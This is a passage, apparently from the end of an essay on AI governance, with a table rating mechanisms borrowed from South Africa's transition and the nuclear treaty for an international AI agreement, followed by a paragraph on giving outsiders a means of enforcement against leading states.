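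| Protection only for those who disclose, with real penalties for silence | South Africa obtained confessions where prosecution seemed likely; aviation reporting | Fairly high |
| Benefits for outsiders paid at the start | South Africa's perpetrators got amnesty at once, while victims waited years for less than the commission had proposed | Moderate |
| A cut-off date before the talks | The nuclear treaty's 1967 date; South Africa's extended deadline | Moderate |
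| Repeated votes for states outside the founding group | The leverage that non-nuclear states lost in 1995 | Low to moderate |
| Keys or supplies that let others enforce an expiry | Bargaining theory and untested proposals | Low |

The last row is the least certain and may matter most. In each of the three transitions, the old regime's supporters eventually became too weak, too old or too divided to keep what the bargain had left them. The drafters of an AI agreement cannot count on a similar decline, so they would have to give outsiders a means of enforcement before the leaders' advantage grew. Nobody has shown that such enforcement works between rival states.
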